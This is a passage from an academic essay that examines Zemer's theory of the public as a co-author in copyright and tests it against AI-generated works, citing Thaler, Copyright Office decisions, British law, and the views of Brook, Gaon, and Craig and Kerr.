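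Zemer also describes the public inconsistently. He calls it "a non-human agent that exists independently of human agency" and sometimes controls what individuals do, but he denies that it has a super mind. He draws this denial from Meijers, who describes collective intentions as states of individuals who stand in social relations to one another. If Meijers is right, the public cannot exist independently of the people in it.

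Gilbert's theory could still help Zemer, because joint commitments create obligations. If authors and readers really are jointly committed to maintaining a public domain, readers have grounds to complain when a publisher tries to restrict access to part of it, even if they did not help to write anything. Zemer later says that authors' shared commitments oblige them to leave resources for later works and to give others access to new works. This is close to Locke's "enough and as good" and to Kwall's idea of the author as a steward.

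### Dialogue without an invitation

In *Dialogical Transactions* (2017), Zemer argues that every work results from dialogue among authors and between authors and the public. One of his examples is an exhibition for which the Smithsonian's National Museum of African Art introduced the South African artist Sandile Zulu to the Brazilian artist Henrique Oliveira. They exchanged ideas for a year and produced eight works, and Oliveira worked with fire for the first time. Zemer thinks such projects encourage the mistaken belief that authors must be invited into dialogue. He prefers the example of the Museum of Modern Art's exhibition on the invention of abstract art, where the curators traced the new style to a network of artists and their audiences, many of whom had never agreed to work together.

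Zemer also complains that copyright scholars use "dialogue" as a loose synonym for communication, though Coombe, Craig and others had already built theories on it. He defines conversation as a low-level exchange that can simply end. For example, a customer who asks for French butter in an Italian shop has exchanged some information and can leave. Dialogue, in his account, has no final word, and it is authentic because each participant must genuinely recognise "the other". The other may be a friend in the studio, a distant artist, an imagined audience or even an object. Zemer counts even works made on a desert island as products of dialogue, because the castaway learned how to create from earlier contact with people.

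In Zemer's account, conversation supplies a common language and undeveloped ideas, which copyright does not protect anyway, but a work needs dialogue to become an expression worthy of protection. The distinction matters to copyright because it lets him place other people's contribution in the expression itself, where he had the most trouble finding it in his earlier arguments.

He supports this with three theorists. The Russian literary philosopher Mikhail Bakhtin held that every utterance exists in relation to other utterances and carries traces of other people's voices. Zemer infers that every meaning is co-authored and that every word a person utters belongs partly to someone else. This may be true of meaning, but "belongs" has a different sense in property law. A gas company does not help to write a customer's letter of complaint, even though the letter responds to the company's actions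 and would make no sense without them.

Zemer also borrows Bakhtin's account of carnival. At medieval carnivals, ordinary people suspended the usual ranks and mocked the Church, whereas official feasts were solemn and confirmed everyone's place. Zemer compares copyright owners to the Church and the public domain to the carnival. His best example is parody. In 1994 the US Supreme Court sided with the rap group 2 Live Crew over its version of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", and accepted that a parodist may need to take the heart of a song so that listeners recognise it. The theory fits this case well because the parodist depends both on Orbison and on an audience that knows the original, but it fits less well when an author isn't answering anyone.

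The philosopher Martin Buber distinguished treating someone as an object ("I-It") from meeting them as a person ("I-Thou"). In genuine dialogue, each participant has the others in mind "in their present and particular being" and turns to them to establish a mutual relation. Buber thought this was rare, but Zemer says every copyrighted work achieves it. When Zemer repeats the definition a few pages later, he replaces "and particular being" with an ellipsis, which removes the requirement that an anonymous public cannot meet. Zulu and Oliveira could meet Buber's standard, but a novelist could not meet it with readers she does not know.

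Buber also leads Zemer to favour stronger moral rights, which let authors claim credit for their work and object to distortions of it, because authors, too, are others who deserve to be seen as they wish. But Orbison might not have wished to be seen through 2 Live Crew's version, and Zemer admits that moral rights create some barriers to free dialogue.

Zemer takes from the physicist David Bohm the idea that people in dialogue create something in common, whereas people in a discussion exchange ideas to win. He finds a plural subject implicit in all three thinkers, and he still relies on Gilbert. But he now says that the plural subject expresses "metaphorically, the will of a collective mind", whereas in 2006 he had insisted that his claim was literal. He retreats only partly, since he repeats that the public's commitment to its culture amounts to a collective intention.

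Zemer could have given up more of the older argument. If an author can be in dialogue with people who never knew of the work, the public no longer has to intend anything. But then the public doesn't have to do anything either, and it is hard to see how being addressed entitles it to a share in the work.

In *Multivoiced Authors* (2017), Zemer places the dialogue inside the author. He objects that scholars who call creativity social look only at outside influences, and he draws on Dialogical Self Theory, a psychological account of the self as made up of several voices. This is a richer picture of writing than the lone genius, but it complicates a theory of public ownership. Once other people's voices have become part of the author's self, it is harder to identify a second party who could own a share.

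The dialogue theory supplements Zemer's claim to a public property right. In *Dialogical Transactions*, he still describes works as joint creations that the public has a right to access, but he now says much less about joint title and much more about access and reuse. He argues, for instance, that people who see street art contribute to its meaning and so have a right to reuse it.

Zemer's example is *Scream Icon*, Derek Seltzer's drawing of a screaming face, which appeared on posters around Los Angeles. Richard Staub photographed one of the posters and used the image, with a red cross over the face, in a video backdrop for the rock band Green Day. In 2013 a federal appeals court ruled that this was fair use, and Zemer reads the decision as confirming that street art is a continuing dialogue. But the judges relied on the new expression and meaning that Staub added. Their reasoning would not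 have helped a neighbour who walked past the poster every day for years and then copied it unchanged.

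## Whether a machine-made work can have an author

Zemer worked out his theory in his book and his articles of 2006 to 2017, before image generators reached the public in 2022. Reichman University lists one title of his on artificial intelligence, "Artificial Intelligence and Copyright", a Hebrew chapter with his former student Aviv Gaon that was due in 2021. The volume came out in 2022. Eyal Brook, who wrote his doctorate under Zemer, cites three pieces from it in *Copyright, Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Nature of the Creative Process* (2025): an introduction by Ofer Grosskopf, a chapter by Gaon alone on the future of intellectual property, and a preface by Zemer, Dov Greenbaum and Gaon on the proper relation between law and technology. Brook refers readers to the preface for the "law of the horse", Judge Frank Easterbrook's phrase for building a special body of law around one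 subject when general principles would do.

Whether Zemer's theory has room for a machine author is therefore mostly a matter of inference from what he wrote about people.

### Works with little human control

Zemer came closest to addressing this question in *The Copyright Moment*, where he discussed Dada art and Abraham Zapruder's film of the Kennedy assassination. In both cases the maker controlled only part of the result.

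Some Dadaists gave up control on purpose. In 1920 Tristan Tzara told would-be poets to cut the words out of a newspaper article, shake them in a bag and copy them down in the order they came out. The poet chooses the article and the procedure, and chance determines the order of the words. Zapruder did not control the event he filmed, but he chose his camera and where to stand, and in 1968 a federal judge held that such choices were enough for copyright. The same judge allowed Josiah Thompson to publish sketches of the frames without permission in a book about the assassination, because the public had an interest in knowing how the president died. Readers got access to the pictures through fair use, without having to be counted as co-authors.

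Someone who types a prompt is closer to Tzara than to Zapruder, whose choice of where to stand and point the camera largely determined what was in the frame. Brook describes a 2019 Israeli case that shows how courts may treat results nobody chose. A printer had run sheets of paper through his press between jobs to clean off leftover ink, and later claimed copyright in them. The court rejected his claim because the machine had produced the sheets at random and they contained none of his creativity. A Dadaist who had done the same thing deliberately could at least have said that he meant to make a work, which is relevant under both Becker's test and Nimmer's. He would still have had trouble showing that he had the particular pattern in mind.

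### The law in the United States and Britain

American copyright law requires a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture he said his Creativity Machine had made autonomously. He named the machine as the author and claimed the copyright for himself, as though he were its employer. The US Copyright Office refused, and in 2023 a federal judge upheld the refusal, calling human authorship a "bedrock requirement". An appeals court in Washington agreed in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later.

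The appeals court reasoned from the details of the copyright statute. An author owns property, has a lifespan that fixes the length of the copyright, leaves heirs, signs transfers and, in a joint work, has intentions. None of this is true of a machine, and most of it is untrue of Zemer's public, which doesn't die, has no heirs and cannot sign anything. A judge who followed this reasoning would reject the public's claim to authorship along with the machine's.

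*Thaler* left open how much a person must do when using a machine. In a report of January 2025, the Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control with the technology then available. It gave the example of a detailed prompt for a cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt did not specify the cat's breed or pose, so the system supplied them, and it also added a human hand that the prompt had not mentioned. People can still claim what they add, for example by altering or arranging the output. The Office had already applied this rule to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book that Kristina Kashtanova illustrated with the image generator Midjourney. It compared prompts to suggestions rather than orders, and it protected the text and the arrangement of words and pictures but not the pictures themselves.

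That decision comes close to what Zemer wants, because one person has rights in part of a book and everyone may use the rest immediately. But the Office could draw the line only because the two parts were separable. In Zemer's copyright moment, the common and individual contributions form an inseparable whole, so he needs shared ownership of all of it.

Britain has a special rule for works that a computer generates without a human author. Since 1988, whoever undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" has counted as its author. Jean-Marc Deltorn and Franck Macrez, whom Brook quotes, say that who this is remains a matter of interpretation. It might be the user or the developer. In a 2006 case about an arcade pool game, the High Court chose the programmer over the player, who had contributed no artistic skill. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the government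 proposed to abolish the rule unless respondents showed that it did some good.

The British rule shows that a legislature can name an author without finding that this person created anything. Parliament could name the public in the same way. That would create the right Zemer wants, but as a legal fiction, and in 2006 he insisted that the public was literally an author.

### An image from ten words

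Suppose a woman types "a fishing village at dawn in the style of Cézanne" into an image generator and keeps the first picture. The company behind the generator trained a model on a huge number of captioned images, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it could turn random noise into a picture that fitted a caption. The woman did not choose the boats or the position of the sun. If she entered the same words again, she would probably get a different village. Zemer has not analysed a case like this, so the answers that follow are inferences from his concepts.

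The machine has no claim under Locke's labour theory, which starts from the premise that people own themselves. Locke wrote that "the Grass my Horse has bit" and "the Turfs my Servant has cut" become his property. By analogy, the picture would belong to whoever has the use of the machine, which could be the company that runs it or the customer who pays. Brook reports that Annemarie Bridy and Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid reached a similar result through employment law, by treating an AI system like an employee whose work belongs to the employer. He objects that a machine receives no salary and cannot agree to a contract, but both are also true of the horse in Locke's example.

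The user's ten words took very little work, but a little labour can be enough to support a claim, as in Locke's example of picking an apple. Her claim is limited, though, because, as Spector points out, labour justifies only the value it adds. The developer's staff worked for years, but on the model, which the company already owns. Enrico Bonadio and Luke McDonagh write, in an article that Brook cites, that a programmer creates only the potential for a work.

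The people who made the training images are harder to classify. Their labour went into pictures that the company fed to the model, which is a much closer connection than supplying a language. Brook borrows Matthew Sag's comparison, that generative AI is more like papier-mâché than collage. The scraps of newspaper in a Dada collage remain recognisable, whereas a generator shreds and mixes its sources so thoroughly that people usually can't pick them out. Zemer counts outside contributors like these as part of the public, so a living illustrator whose pictures helped to train the model would seem to have no share of her own.

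Many such people would find this unacceptable. The New York State Bar Association's *Copyright Law in the Age of AI* describes lawsuits in which George R. R. Martin and other writers accuse OpenAI of training its models on their novels without permission. Visual artists have brought similar complaints against the makers of image generators. These writers and artists are suing as owners of particular works. Zemer's theory does not rule out their suits, because individual authors keep a share in their own books whatever happens to the output. But it would credit the public for whatever their work contributes to new pictures.

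Zemer's argument for the public as an author applies more literally to machine-made works. He had trouble showing that people who merely speak a language labour on every novel written in it. With an image generator, millions of people's holiday photographs and captions go into the process as files. Their contribution is still spread extremely thinly, like the tomato juice poured into the sea in Nozick's example, but there is a record of it.

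The user's intention is a weak basis for calling them the author. The user had a fishing village in mind, but this mental representation was vague and determined few of the details. In The US-Israel Legal Review (2026), Brook compares such a user to a patron who asks a painter for a portrait of his dog in a regal setting. The patron supplies the idea, and the painter is the author of the expression. By this comparison the user is not the author, but in this case there is no painter who could be the author instead.

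The developer never thought of this village, but it did intend people to make pictures with its product. Zemer accepts an intention no more specific than that when he says that the public intends to take part in creating works. A company also has the organisational structure that Tollefsen requires and the public lacks. If a general intention to help create works is enough, the company is the clearest group author of the picture. This is awkward for Zemer, who aims to reduce private control over culture. He could reply that companies intend to sell a service while the public intends to sustain a culture, but publishers also want to make money, and nobody thinks that this prevents them from intending to make books.

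Zemer's distinction between conversation and dialogue is more useful here. A single prompt resembles his example of the customer who asks for French butter. Jason Allen, by contrast, said that he entered at least 624 prompts to produce *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Zemer lets an object be "the other" in a dialogue, so an artist who keeps reacting to what a machine produces might be in dialogue with it even if it recognises nobody. The number of prompts didn't persuade the Copyright Office, which refused to register the picture unless Allen gave up any claim to the machine-made parts. Zemer's account seems more realistic about how such an artist works, but it doesn't settle when prompting becomes a dialogue, which a registrar would need to know.

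### If the public can be an author, can a machine?

Zemer holds that the public can be an author without being conscious. A defender of machine authorship can argue from this that if one non-human author does not need consciousness, a machine cannot be ruled out as an author for lacking it.

Zemer's use of Durkheim, who likened society to a brain, strengthens the parallel. None of the billions of numbers in an image model contains a fishing village, just as no brain cell contains a thought. The brain cells in Durkheim's comparison are not minds, which weakens the objection that he was talking about an association of minds and the numbers are not one.

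The best reply comes from Gilbert, who holds that a plural subject depends on a joint commitment. An image generator has made no commitment to anyone, and its parts cannot make one. On this view, the public's intention consists of things people have done, so the public can lack a consciousness of its own without being like a machine.

This reply works, but it requires Zemer to give up the idea that the public exists independently of human agency. It also makes his case depend on the claim for which his evidence is weakest, that people really have committed themselves to taking part in authorship. Brook mentions Jared Vasconcellos Grubow's suggestion that the terms of use a customer accepts with a click could supply the intention needed for joint authorship with a machine. This seems far-fetched, since a machine cannot agree to anything. But the customer does accept the terms by clicking,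 whereas Zemer's tacit agreement binds people simply because they are human.

Among writers close to Zemer, Gaon goes furthest towards accepting a machine as an author. His doctoral dissertation, *Artificially Intelligent Copyright* (2019), argues that AI can be regarded as an author under the standards of intellectual property if people stop assuming that only human creations deserve protection. Zemer sat on the supervisory committee, but the dissertation doesn't appear to apply his theory. Gaon tests AI against four standard justifications of intellectual property, based on utility, natural law, private property and social planning, and finds that the utilitarian one supports rights in AI works. He also doesn't seem to credit machines with an inner life. The IPKat's *Book review* (2022) quotes his later book as saying that AI writing has no "soul" and that even the most advanced system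 is merely "guessing" which words are likely.

Carys Craig and Ian Kerr reach the opposite conclusion in *The Death of the AI Author* (2021), starting from ideas much like Zemer's. They too reject the Romantic author and describe authorship as dialogue. They argue that calling a machine an author is a category mistake that no improvement in technology could correct. In their view, authorship is a way for people to communicate and to develop as selves in relation to others, so a system without such relations is not engaged in authorship, however good its pictures are. Their argument builds on Craig's relational theory of authorship and does not depend on public ownership.

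They also think the AI author revives the Romantic author, a lone source of original works. Margot Kaminski, whom Brook cites, draws a different conclusion from the same history. She says the Romantic author was deeply human, but American copyright has already moved so far from him that an algorithmic author might disrupt it surprisingly little. Both views can be right because they concern different features of the Romantic author. Craig and Kerr object to his isolation, which a machine author would share, while Kaminski is thinking of his humanity, which copyright doesn't need if it exists only to encourage the production of works.

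Zemer rejects the idea that authors create in isolation, but his account of authorship still relies heavily on human qualities. His individual author contributes personality and judgment, and his dialogue requires participants to recognise one another. This puts him closer to Craig and Kerr. But their argument also counts against his treating the public as an author, because the public as a single entity does not communicate or develop a self. They can value the many exchanges between authors and readers without supposing one large author behind them.

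Brook's position lies between these. He cites Zemer on the collective character of creation, then says that the critique of the Romantic author has to include tools and materials as well as people. He argues that creativity today comes partly from an exchange between the artist and the things around her, so machines can count as partners in the creative process to a limited extent. He does not make them owners, since a machine cannot hold, license or enforce a right. Zemer's public has the same difficulty until somebody acts for it, as it did with the appeals court's list.

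### When no individual author remains

Zemer's copyright moment requires both commonly owned material and an individual's creative contribution. If ten words are too little to count as a creative contribution, the picture of the fishing village never has a copyright moment. On this reading, no one can own the picture exclusively, and it remains commonly owned, like the material it came from.

One could instead remove the individual from Zemer's pair of authors and conclude that the public is the only author, in which case the village would belong wholly to the public. This fits his suspicion that "unowned" usually just means "not privately owned", but it fits less well with his definition of a work, which always includes an individual.

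Either way, the woman who typed the prompt could not stop others from copying the picture, but the two readings could lead to different policies. If nobody owns machine-made pictures, nobody can charge for them, but if the public owns them, a government could claim to act on the public's behalf and demand a fee from companies that sell them. Some readers would welcome the fee as payment for everyone's contribution to the training data. But it would also mean charging for access that had been a right, which conflicts with Zemer's consistent aim of letting people use culture more freely.

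Under American law, anyone may already copy such a picture because it has no human author. Zemer's theory adds a reason why people deserve that access but doesn't expand it. It would make a practical difference only where a person has contributed enough to claim copyright, as Kashtanova did, because the public would then share the rights in her text and arrangement.

Brook sets out the case for leaving machine-made works free to all. Machines do not respond to incentives, so copyright gives them no reason to create more. Free use also does some justice to the people whose works trained the models, and it keeps large companies from accumulating exclusive rights in huge amounts of output. He also reports the fear that companies will invest less if they cannot own what their systems produce. This objection is weakened by the developer's copyright in its software, which lets the developer charge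 for using the generator even if the pictures are free. Pamela Samuelson noticed in 1986 that some people find unowned output intolerable, and she summed up their view as "Rights must be given to someone." Zemer could agree with them and say that the rights should go to the public.

Brook prefers a separate, weaker right for machine-made works. He takes up a proposal by Martin Senftleben and Laurens Buijtelaar to model it on the rights of record producers, which protect an investment and don't depend on authorship. The right could be narrower than copyright and expire sooner. The shorter term would answer Zemer's complaint about the length of protection, but the right would still give somebody exclusive control over works that had no individual author, which seems to be more private control than Zemer's theory allows. Brook puts more weight on the human element in his 2026 article, where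 he writes, "We protect art not because it is beautiful, but because it is human."

Any rule that treats machine-made works worse than human ones gives people a reason to lie about how a work was made. Brook retells an example from Bonadio and McDonagh in which a team linked to University College London built a system that composed music by analysing hit songs. The record company that paid for it feared how listeners would react if they learned where the music came from, so it kept the machine secret and let human composers act as the rights-holders and collect royalties. Under Zemer's theory this deception would gain less, because the public would have reasonable access to the songs whoever wrote them, though the composers would still have collected the individual author's share.
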